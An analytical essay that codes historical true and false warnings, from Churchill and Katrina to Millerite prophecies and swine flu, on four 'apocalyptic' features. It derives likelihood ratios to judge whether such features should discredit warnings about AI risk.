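Alarm about Germany was not confined to a small group, although Churchill is often remembered as a lone voice. The copy of his amendment in the Churchill Archives Centre (1934) carries six names, including those of the former ministers Robert Horne and Leo Amery. That February, a secret committee of senior officials had already named Germany as the ultimate potential enemy. Stanley Baldwin, who replied for the government, disagreed with Churchill mainly about how quickly Germany would catch up. According to *Britain Must Not Lag*, a newspaper report of the debate, Baldwin thought Germany unlikely to match Britain in the air for two years, but many who heard him still concluded that Britain had to build more aircraft. Hansard records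 that two years later, when Churchill announced "a period of consequences", he reminded the Commons that nearly 200 Conservative members had supported having a minister to co-ordinate defence. German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, though over eight months rather than the ten days in Churchill's warning.

Ivor van Heerden, a hurricane researcher at Louisiana State University, sounded much more like a prophet. NOVA's *The Man Who Knew* quotes him as saying in October 2004, ten months before Hurricane Katrina, that a slow hurricane of Category 3 or above, on a scale of five, would flood New Orleans and that "New Orleans as we now know it will no longer exist". The full interview, in NOVA's *The Man Who Predicted Katrina*, compares Louisiana to a terminally ill patient. Van Heerden described 300,000 people trapped by water higher than their roofs and surrounded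 by a "witches' brew of toxins", and almost a million people left homeless.

His warning presented the catastrophe as imminent and called for urgent action. He said it was "right on the horizon" and became more likely every year, as the wetlands that protect New Orleans from storm surges fell apart. He wanted the federal government to start work on the wetlands at once and to spend the $16 billion to $20 billion needed to save the city.

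The small group is absent here too, though less clearly. Some officials "basically scoffed" when the researchers spoke of levees giving way. But the LSU Reveille, the university's newspaper, reports that van Heerden's team had persuaded the city and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund Hurricane Pam, a 2004 exercise in which government agencies practiced responding to a flooded New Orleans. FEMA took the warning seriously enough to help pay for the exercise, even if many of its staff dismissed it.

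Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and caused more than a thousand deaths, according to NOVA's *Storm That Drowned a City*. Van Heerden was right about the flood but only partly right about how it would happen. He admitted afterwards that "all of us had been lulled" by assurances from the Army Corps of Engineers that the levees it had built would never fail. They broke in 28 places. By his account, the two canals whose broken walls did the most damage had faced only Category 1 or 2 conditions.

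Volcanologists' warnings can have the same three features without any of this imagery. In April 1991 steam explosions began on Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which had been quiet for about 500 years. Scientists from the Philippine volcanology institute and the US Geological Survey set up instruments and published a scale of five alert levels. On 7 June they raised the alert to level 4, meaning a major eruption was possible within 24 hours, and the authorities widened the evacuation. Nobody can outrun the clouds of hot gas and ash that such an eruption sends downhill, so people had to leave beforehand. The main eruption came on 15 June and was one of the largest of the century. It killed hundreds of people, many of them under roofs that collapsed beneath wet ash. The Geological Survey later estimated that the forecast had saved at least 5,000 lives. Two government agencies issued the warning,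 so this case lacks the small group.

The Covid-19 warning is similar. On 31 January 2020, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong estimated in *The Lancet* that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had caught the new coronavirus by 25 January, far more than the official count. They wrote that outbreaks in major cities around the world "could become inevitable" without large-scale public health measures, and called for them immediately. This warning did not come only from a small group either, since the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency the day before. The organization later estimated that there were about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

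Other people warned about Covid earlier in January, when fewer experts were worried. A coder who chose one of them might mark the small-group feature as present. The same warning can lose this feature within weeks as evidence comes in.

### Warnings that few experts shared

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The paper was dry and technical. That September, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, Molina and Rowland called for an end to CFC emissions.

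Molina and Rowland expected serious ozone loss to take decades, so their warning lacked imminence. It did have urgency, because the gases last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Ozone loss would continue long after people stopped using them, and anyone who waited to see the damage would act too late. The US National Academy of Sciences did not back the science until 1976, so in 1974 Molina and Rowland belonged to a small group. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The warning counts as true rather than averted because scientists measured the thinning.

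Yukinobu Okamura's warning about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was much narrower. Okamura, a tsunami expert at a Japanese government research institute, attended a nuclear safety panel's meeting in June 2009. The panel's review of the plant ignored new evidence suggesting that an enormous tsunami had struck the region in 869. "I would like to ask why you have not touched on this at all," he told the panel, and called it "unacceptable", according to *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012). *Japanese Nuclear Plant's Safety Analysts Brushed Off Risk of Tsunami* (Nakamura and Harlan, 2011) reported after the disaster that an executive of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had rebuffed him.

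Okamura called for action by asking the panel to examine the evidence, but he gave no date and did not claim that delay would be fatal. The most doubtful of the eight codings is whether he belonged to a small group. An archived Japanese news report, *TEPCO ignored latest research on tsunami*, says that experts had repeatedly called the company's estimates far too low. In December 2008, TEPCO itself ran a trial calculation using two models of the 869 tsunami from Okamura's institute and got a water level of 8.6 to 8.9 metres, while the plant could withstand about six. Small-group membership still counts as present because the government-approved standard rested on older guidelines from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and no official body had endorsed the new reading of the 869 evidence.

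Much of what now makes the Fukushima story sound urgent comes from later events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that TEPCO did not report its 2008 simulations to the nuclear regulator until a meeting on 7 March 2011. A regulator who was there recalled telling the company that, if the numbers were true, "a speedy response was necessary". Four days later a wave of about 14 metres knocked out the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) reports that TEPCO's 2006 president testified that information about the threat had never reached him.

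Many people warned about finance before 2008, so the choice of warner matters more here than in the other cases. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that banks and funds paid their managers in ways that rewarded taking risks that seldom go wrong but are ruinous when they do. He said this had made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely, though still improbable. He suggested that managers keep some of their own money in what they managed, so that they would share in later losses. Rajan gave no date and did not say that time was running out. Few in the room agreed, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the premise largely misguided.

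Rajan therefore meets the criteria of a small group and a call to act. The economist Nouriel Roubini, who told an IMF audience in September 2006 that a housing bust and a deep recession were coming, would also have met the imminence criterion. Rajan is the better choice because he described the weakness in the financial system itself, but a critic could fairly object that he is also one of the calmer candidates.

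### The quiet warning about asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, included asbestos among four dusty trades in her report for 1898. She cited confirmed cases of lung injury and the "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Deane wrote that the effects were injurious where these particles hung in the air of a workroom, "as might have been expected". Gee and Greenberg quote her at length in *Asbestos*, their history of the case, and note that other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910.

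Deane scores on none of the four features. She reported harm that had already occurred and made no forecast, so her warning lacks imminence. She did not say that delay would make the problem harder to solve. She discussed which mortality statistics would settle the matter, but she made no request of anyone in the passages on asbestos. She also had the backing of a government agency, because her remarks appeared in the annual report of the Chief Inspector of Factories with support from the medical inspector. This counts as backing even though her warning had little effect, since officials can publish a warning and then do nothing about it. Gee and Greenberg write that people ignored the inspectors' reports, though nobody refuted them.

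The evidence against asbestos accumulated slowly. In 1906 a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. In 1930 a British government study of 363 workers found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but barely enforced them, and banned asbestos completely only in 1999. Gee and Greenberg, writing around 2001, estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. The asbestos warning was the plainest of the eight, and the estimated death toll is far higher than that of Katrina, Pinatubo and the Japanese tsunami combined.

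Deane's warning sounded different from van Heerden's because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so Deane had no date to give and no year was more critical than the next. Someone warning about a hurricane season or a swelling volcano does have a date. How a warning sounds, true or false, therefore depends partly on how fast the hazard moves. If false warnings mostly concern sudden disasters and true ones mostly concern slow poisons, the false ones will sound more apocalyptic because their hazards are faster. Someone who believes that an AI could escape human control within a few years will say so in urgent language, whether or not they are right.

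### The count

| Warning | Imminence | Urgency | Small group | Call to act | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill on German air power, 1934 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Van Heerden on New Orleans, 2004 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Okamura on Fukushima, 2009 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rajan on finance, 2005 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Molina and Rowland on ozone, 1974 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
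| Deane on asbestos, 1898 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Volcanologists on Pinatubo, 1991 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues on Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Count** | **4 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **0 of 8** |

Most of the people whose warnings were right asked for action, and more than half said that delay would be harmful. Both are to be expected from anyone who sincerely believes in a serious danger, so pointing them out in a warning about AI does little to discredit it.

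The zero in the last column is more favourable to the critics, because Coxon's warning may well combine imminence with the small group, and none of these eight true warnings does. All four warnings of a near danger had official support, and the three without it gave no date. This may be more than coincidence, since a near danger has often begun to show up on instruments or in hospitals, where other experts can see it too.

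The finding that none of the eight warnings had all four features is uncertain. A coder who followed popular memory and marked Churchill and van Heerden as isolated would find all four in two of them. The sample is also very small. If 31% of all true warnings had all four features, the chance of drawing eight that all lacked the full set would be 0.69⁸, or about 5%, so the table is just about compatible with a true rate of nearly a third. Imminence appears in four of the eight, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 22% to 78%. These ranges assume a random sample, but the cases are well known and chosen by hand. The cases are enough to show that true warnings often have some of the features, but any likelihood ratio built from them will be rough.

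None of the eight events was an extinction, though the war that Churchill feared killed tens of millions of people and Covid-19 killed many millions. Using these rates for AI therefore assumes that people who are right about a danger to everyone would talk much like people who were right about smaller dangers. If anything, those warning of the larger danger would probably sound more urgent, which would make the features weaker evidence against them.

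### How Clarke and Eddy chose their cases

Two of the eight warners, van Heerden and Okamura, appear in Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). In Greek myth, Cassandra could see the future but nobody believed her. Explaining the method to Big Think, Clarke said he and Eddy had noticed that the investigation after a disaster almost always found somebody who had predicted it. "That person was an outlier," he said. "They were an expert but the other experts disagreed." The book presents seven such people from the past and seven living people who might be Cassandras, including one who warns about AI.

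This procedure guarantees that the warnings were true, because it starts from disasters, and nearly guarantees that few people were alarmed, because it looks for an expert whom other experts rejected. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article by Clarke, lists several of the cases and adds, "All were ignored." The volcanologists at Pinatubo could not have qualified, because people listened to them. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* points out a similar omission from Japan, where many people apparently warned that tsunami defences were too low and at least one of them was believed, so a nuclear site got adequate protection. A reader who learned about true warnings only from the book would conclude that people who are right are typically alone, because Clarke and Eddy looked for people who were.

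A feature common among ignored warnings can be the reason they were ignored. Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that decision-makers respond to an alarmed expert by asking who else believes the warning, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. If officials dismiss warnings because few experts share them, such warnings will be overrepresented in a collection of dismissed warnings.

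Retelling can make the warnings sound even more prophetic. Clarke told Big Think that somebody had testified, before the Fukushima reactors were built, that a tsunami would one day destroy them. He may have meant Okamura, but the plant was nearly 40 years old when Okamura spoke, and his recorded words concern an old tsunami that the panel had overlooked. Clarke also said the New Orleans Cassandra lost his job for predicting the flood, but van Heerden was still running storm models at the university the weekend Katrina approached. A coder who relied on these summaries instead of the original statements would find more apocalyptic features than the warnings had.

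Clarke and Eddy believe their cases can help tell a Cassandra from a Chicken Little. They drew up a guide called the Cassandra coefficient, which has 24 factors. Garber (2017) reports in *Warnings*, a review of the book, that these include an off-putting personality and a predicted event that has never happened before. But the book gives only a little attention to warnings that failed, so it cannot show whether such traits are rarer among people who were wrong.

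Bayesian Investor, who invests for a living, sees the problem in the book's example from the 2008 crisis, an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup. Thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with a particular company, and there is "too little difference between their prescient warnings and their mistaken ones". The reviewer also applied the coefficient to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, another of the book's successes, and found that it would have given them fairly low priority.

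Removing the book's cases from the count shows how much they affect it. The last row also leaves out Rajan because the crisis he warned about is one of the book's examples, though he is not the analyst it describes.

| Cases counted | Imminence | Urgency | Small group | Call to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Without van Heerden and Okamura | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
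| Without the 2008 crisis as well | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The share of cases with a small group falls from 38% to 33%, and then to 20%. The first drop would be larger if van Heerden had been coded as an outlier, as the book portrays him. The share would then start at 50%, or four of the eight cases, and he would be the only warner with all four features. Removing the two cases would lower the share to 33% and leave no warner with all four features.

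The asbestos case comes from a selective collection too. Gee and Greenberg's history appeared in a European Environment Agency series. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), says that most cases in the series are ones where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. This selection favours slow hazards and quiet warnings, which are easy to ignore for decades. Leaving out asbestos as well would reduce the table to Churchill, the ozone chemists, Pinatubo and Covid-19. All four warnings were urgent and called for action, three concerned imminent dangers, and only the ozone chemists belonged to a small group.

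## How apocalyptic the false warnings sounded

The nine false warnings below fall into three groups: religious prophecies that named a date, secular predictions of mass death, and official alerts about health or farming. Critics of AI warnings mostly cite the first two groups.

The false warnings are coded by the same rules as the true ones, with one dated statement or short episode for each case. A claim that people must act early to escape the harm also counts as urgency, because some of the predicted harms, such as Judgment Day and the eruption of Pinatubo, are ones nobody could prevent.

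### Three prophecies with a date

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher from New York State, believed that the Book of Daniel revealed when Christ would return and destroy the wicked by fire. He read the 2,300 days mentioned in one verse as years and counted from 457 BC, his date for a Persian king's order to rebuild Jerusalem, which brought him to 1843. When he first preached about this in 1831, the predicted end was 12 years away, too far off to count as imminent. Early in 1843 he announced that Christ would come between 21 March of that year and 21 March 1844. When that period passed, some of his followers decided the calculation was wrong and settled on 22 October 1844. Miller accepted the new date shortly before it arrived. The coding uses this last prediction.

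Estimates of Miller's following vary widely. Christianity Today's *William Miller* (2008) reports more than 50,000 believers and up to a million curious people. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025) says the believers must have numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Miller himself estimated about 50,000, and the lower figure is more credible because a preacher has little reason to understate his success.

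The Millerites gave calmer instructions than their reputation suggests. Wait (1993), in *The End of the World*, reports that their first conference, in 1840, urged converts to stay in their churches, purify their lives and carry on with their daily affairs until the end. In the last week before 22 October 1844, many did stop working. According to *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, an Adventist history, merchants closed their shops, farmers left potatoes in the ground, and many people gave away their goods. Newspapers also printed stories, most of them unchecked, of believers who put on white robes and jumped from trees. One paper reported that Millerism was filling the new asylum in New Hampshire. Wait checked the superintendent's reports and found that Millerism accounted for between 8 and 12 of the first 76 patients, and for 3 of the 104 admitted the following year. After the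 date passed, many followers gave up, while others reinterpreted the prophecy and founded churches that still exist.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. She probably had a few dozen followers at most, and some of them were psychologists and their assistants posing as believers. Three of the psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, described the group in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In their account, the believers had avoided publicity before the date but began seeking converts once the flood failed to come. The book became the standard evidence that a failed prophecy can strengthen belief.

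The psychologists' own notes contradict much of this. Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers. Martin told an observer that her job until the cataclysm was to gather new followers. Days before the predicted flood, members spent a long session pressing five visiting boys to accept that they were among the 144,000 who would be saved. Believers also rehearsed a password and removed all metal from their clothes.

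Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", influenced what happened that night. When no saucer came, he ridiculed Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then returned and said his doubts had gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote down the message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly checked 24 volumes of her later teachings and found no defence of the prophecy.

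The evidence about what members believed afterwards is weaker than the evidence about their recruiting. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever recanted, and relies partly on their failure to mention the prophecy in later writings. But studies of other groups had similar findings, including two that found failed predictions reduced the Jehovah's Witnesses' recruiting. The recruiting before the date matters most for the coding. The notes show that Martin's group did much to call people to act, though a reader who trusted the 1956 book might doubt it.

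Harold Camping, who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio in California, predicted that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world on 21 October. He had previously expected the end in September 1994. Nobody has a reliable count of his followers, since they were radio listeners, not members of a church. He told them to pray for mercy and warn other people, and Family Radio paid for thousands of billboards. One retired transport worker in New York spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements. After May, Camping said that an invisible judgment had taken place and that the world would still end on 21 October. In March 2012 he called his date-setting sinful and said he would not do it again.

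All three prophecies have all four features. Each named a date within a year or so, said that people had to prepare before then, and told them how. The relevant experts are presumably clergy and theologians, and few of them agreed with the prophecies. Miller counted about 200 ministers on his side, but no major denomination endorsed his date.

### Famine, nuclear war and influenza

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists this prediction among the failures that should make readers sceptical of warnings about AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that people who thought the Earth could not sustain four billion inhabitants now share it with eight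 billion.

Ehrlich's prediction counts as false, not as an averted case, even though plant breeders and farmers greatly increased harvests during those years. He had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so if a programme did prevent them, he was wrong about that as well.

Ehrlich's warning was urgent and described an imminent disaster, since he argued that delay in limiting births would cause even more deaths. He also called on the US government to promote population control at home and abroad. Fear of famine extended beyond a small group. CSIS notes that the *New Republic* had announced an age of famine in 1964, and in 1967 a panel of the US president's science advisers called for an unprecedented effort to solve the world food problem. The panel did not endorse Ehrlich's death toll, but it shared his fear that food supplies would fall short.

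Several of the failed predictions about war that Mueller collected are less apocalyptic by these criteria than they sound. After the Second World War, the ambassador Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a worse war than the last. As Mueller quotes them, neither gave a date or called for action. H. G. Wells thought the end of all life was "close at hand", which counts as imminence, but he also thought nobody could evade it. In 1979, Hans Morgenthau wrote that the international system was "too unstable to survive for long", which barely counts as imminence. He was also fatalistic, which rules out both urgency and a call to act. Mueller describes him as "far from unusual" in his pessimism, so he was not one of a small group either.

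The count includes only Morgenthau, because he, Grew and Toynbee all predicted the same third world war. His claim that war was inevitable was false, but the absence of a war doesn't show whether nuclear war was a real danger in 1979.

Two of Mueller's other examples do not clearly belong among the false warnings. Mueller treats the statement that the next war would wipe out European civilisation as a failed prediction about chemical weapons. But it seems to come from a 1932 speech by Stanley Baldwin that was mainly about bombers, and bombers did destroy much of many European cities in the next war. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) warned that people would soon have to choose between extinction and ridding the world of nuclear weapons. It has imminence, urgency and a call to act. But Mueller takes the peaceful end of the Cold War as support for the view that society can restrain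 a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If that is what happened, the danger Schell warned of was at least partly averted.

The swine flu warning of 1976 came from the US government. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. They had caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner list the reasons experts expected the new strain to return. New strains typically caused a few cases at the end of one flu season and an epidemic in the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every 11 years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

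A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and some colleagues rejected this because many people could fall ill and die while the vaccine was being distributed. President Gerald Ford then consulted leading scientists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The warning therefore had the same features as the true warnings about Pinatubo and Covid-19: imminence, urgency and a call to act, but no small group. It also did not sound like prophecy, since officials had taken care to keep the press from presenting the outbreak as "gloom and doom".

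Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, a fifth of the population, before stopping because of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The vaccine could hardly have averted the epidemic, because countries without a vaccination programme had no swine flu either. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew in 1976.

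### *The Limits to Growth*

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists resource depletion and toxic pollution among the disasters that were supposed to destroy civilisation and so far have not. The best-known warning about them is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its main forecast is not yet due, although people often cite it as a failed prophecy.

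The researchers used the World3 model to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. They presented the results as scenarios that depended on what people did. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, industrial output and food per person peak in the early decades of the 21st century. Population starts to fall some decades later, as death rates rise. The book concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072.

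The claim that *The Limits to Growth* predicted exhausted mines and oil wells by the 1990s comes from a table of resources. It showed that known reserves of gold would last 9 years and those of oil 20 years if consumption kept growing exponentially and nobody found any more. If reserves turned out to be five times larger, gold would last 29 years and oil 50. The book expected further discoveries, so the lower figures were not forecasts.

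Later comparisons with real data have not settled the dispute. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that 30 years of data matched the standard run better than it matched the two other scenarios he tested. But that run shows continued growth for those years, so the match is weak evidence about whether a collapse will follow. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that recent data fitted two scenarios about equally well, and although growth stops in both, only one ends in a collapse.

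This warning is therefore undecided and stays out of the count. It has urgency, because in the model switching to sustainable policies in 1975 produced a stable world, while switching in 2000 was too late. It also has a call to act and probably a small group, since many economists rejected it and no official body had endorsed it. It lacks imminence, so scoring it as false would slightly lower the share of false warnings with imminence.

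### False alarms that frightened few people

Hansen and Tickner's other three false positives did not sound at all apocalyptic. They belong in the count because they were still false warnings, though people who compile lists of failed prophecies have no reason to include them.

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on saccharin, but Congress instead required a label warning that the sweetener "may be hazardous to your health". Any cancers would have taken years to develop, and nobody claimed that the risk would soon become impossible to control. The warning's only apocalyptic feature was a call to act. Hansen and Tickner point out that the regulators could not have known that the cancer finding in rats would not apply to humans.

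The warning about irradiated food also has only one of the features, a call to act. The Food and Drug Administration approved irradiation of canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency was telling producers to stop, but it gave no date for any harm and no reason to think that delay would be disastrous. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the evidence and found food irradiated at ordinary doses safe to eat.

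The corn blight warning of 1971 has more of the features. The US Department of Agriculture pushed for extra planting before the next harvest, which counts as imminence and a call to act. It also counts as urgency, because extra planting would come too late once the blight had ruined the summer's crop. The department may never have said this explicitly, though, and Hansen and Tickner found very little literature on the case. Few people would call the warning apocalyptic, yet it scores as high as Ehrlich's, because the four features partly measure whether a danger is close and somebody wants to do something about it.

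### The count

| Warning | Imminence | Urgency | Small group | Call to act | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's followers on the Second Coming, 1844 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Martin's group on a flood, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camping on Judgment Day, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ehrlich on famine, 1968 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Morgenthau on nuclear war, 1979 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
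| US health officials on swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US regulators on saccharin, 1977 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| US regulators on irradiated food, 1968 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| US Department of Agriculture on corn blight, 1971 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Count** | **7 of 9** | **6 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** | **3 of 9** |

The rates depend heavily on which groups one includes.

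| Cases counted | Imminence | Urgency | Small group | Call to act | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Religious prophecies and secular alarms | 100% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| All nine | 78% | 67% | 33% | 89% | 33% |
| The six non-religious warnings | 67% | 50% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Leaving out the three mild false alarms raises the share of false warnings with all four features from a third to a half, and the share with imminence from 78% to 100%. A critic who looks only at religious prophecies finds all four features in every one. None of the six non-religious false warnings has all four, and neither does any of the eight true warnings. Urgency is slightly less common among the non-religious false warnings (50%) than among the true warnings (63%).

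The overall figure is a weighted average. If r is the share of religious prophecies among the false warnings, then

overall rate = r × (rate in religious prophecies) + (1 − r) × (rate in other false warnings)

For imminence, with r equal to one-third, this gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3, or 7/9. The one-third comes from choosing three cases from each group, and nothing in the history of warnings makes it the correct share. If a critic added 200 religious predictions from a catalogue like the one Thelot mentions, and each had all four features, the share of false warnings with all four would rise from 33% to 97% without teaching the critic anything new about secular warnings. Whether religious prophecies belong in the comparison at all depends on the choice of reference class.

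The samples are also tiny. If only 37% of religious prophecies had all four features, there would still be about a 5% chance that three random ones all had them. If 39% of non-religious false warnings had all four, there would be about a 5% chance that none of six random ones did. As with the true warnings, the cases are not a random sample.

None of the non-religious warnings came from a small group, partly because Hansen and colleagues required regulatory action, so every warning they supplied had a government agency behind it. Clarke and Eddy's book has the opposite problem, because they selected true warnings that other experts had rejected. The earlier scoring also produced two false warnings that were not among Hansen and colleagues' four, the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism and the prediction that faulty Y2K chips would bring down essential services. Andrew Wakefield's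 MMR warning had a small group and a call to act, since he recommended giving the vaccines separately. The Y2K chip warning had every feature except a small group. Adding both gives 11 cases, of which 73% have imminence, 64% urgency, 36% a small group, 91% a call to act and 27% all four features. Each rate is within about six percentage points of the rate for the original nine.

The high rate of imminence has a different cause. A prediction with a near date can fail quickly, while one with a distant date or none stays undecided. Wait notes that nearly every Christian denomination in Miller's time taught that Christ would return, and that Miller startled people by claiming it would happen within little more than a decade. The churches that gave no date have never had to admit a failure. Ehrlich's famine was due in the 1970s and counts as false, while the deadline in *The Limits to Growth*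 is 2072. Some of the difference in imminence between the false warnings (78%) and the true ones (50%) therefore comes from the scoring, and the difference would probably shrink once the slow predictions came due.

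## Turning feature rates into a likelihood ratio

We can calculate a feature's likelihood ratio from its rates in the two tables of cases. Imminence appeared in four of the eight true warnings and seven of the nine false ones, so its ratio is 0.50/0.78, or 0.64. If these rates were exact, learning that a warning names a near date would cut the odds that it is true by about a third.

### How much seventeen cases can settle

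*An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives a standard formula for the uncertainty in a ratio of two proportions. If a feature appears in a of m true warnings and b of n false ones, and R is the likelihood ratio, the 95% range runs from

R ÷ e^(1.96s) to R × e^(1.96s), where s = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

For imminence, s is √(1/4 − 1/8 + 1/7 − 1/9), or about 0.396, and e^(1.96s) is about 2.17. Dividing and multiplying 0.64 by 2.17 gives a range from 0.30 to 1.40. If many people drew random samples of warnings and calculated a range this way, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true ratio. The formula assumes large samples, so with eight and nine cases the range is only a rough estimate.

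The formula fails when a count is zero, as it is for true warnings with all four features. *Compbdt*, a paper about software for comparing medical tests, cites a comparison of 73 ways to calculate such ranges, in which the best method added 0.5 to the observed counts. The last row of the table uses the simpler formula with the same adjustment.

| Feature | True warnings | False warnings | Likelihood ratio | 95% range |
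|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | 4 of 8 | 7 of 9 | 0.64 | 0.30 to 1.40 |
| Urgency | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 0.94 | 0.46 to 1.90 |
| Small group | 3 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 1.13 | 0.31 to 4.07 |
| Call to act | 7 of 8 | 8 of 9 | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.40 |
| Imminence, urgency and call to act together | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 to 1.72 |
| All four | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 0.16 | 0.01 to 2.67 |

Every range includes 1, so the cases do not show that any of these features counts against a warning. The best estimates for urgency, small group and call to act are all close to 1. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reproduces a rough scale that doctors use for such ratios. On that scale, a ratio between 0.5 and 1 is a "minimal decrease" in the likelihood of disease, and only a ratio below 0.1 is a large and often conclusive decrease.

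A larger study could settle the question for imminence. If the rates stayed at 50% and 78%, 26 true and 26 false warnings would bring the whole range below 1. For urgency, where the rates are 63% and 67%, it would take more than a thousand of each, and a difference that small would hardly matter.

The estimate for imminence also depends on a few doubtful decisions. Morgenthau's prediction of nuclear war barely counted as imminent, and coding it as not imminent raises the ratio from 0.64 to 0.75. The tables leave out two warnings with near dates, Schell's about nuclear weapons and the more modest of the Y2K claims, because people may have averted the harm. Counting both as true gives 0.77, and counting both as false gives 0.61. Leaving out the three religious prophecies gives 0.75 for imminence and 1.25 for urgency, which would make an urgent warning slightly more credible than one without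 urgency.

### The lowest the ratio can go

A critic could reply that these nine false warnings are too few and too tame, and that a full catalogue of failed prophecies would look much worse. But there is a limit to how much a longer catalogue can lower the ratio. The denominator, P(F | not T), is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and dividing by a number no larger than 1 cannot make the numerator smaller. Therefore

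P(F | T) / P(F | not T) ≥ P(F | T)

The likelihood ratio is never lower than the feature's rate among true warnings. If half of all true warnings sound apocalyptic, the resemblance can at most halve the odds, even if all false warnings sound apocalyptic too. Halving the odds lowers a probability of 10% to 5.3%, and one of 50% to 33%.

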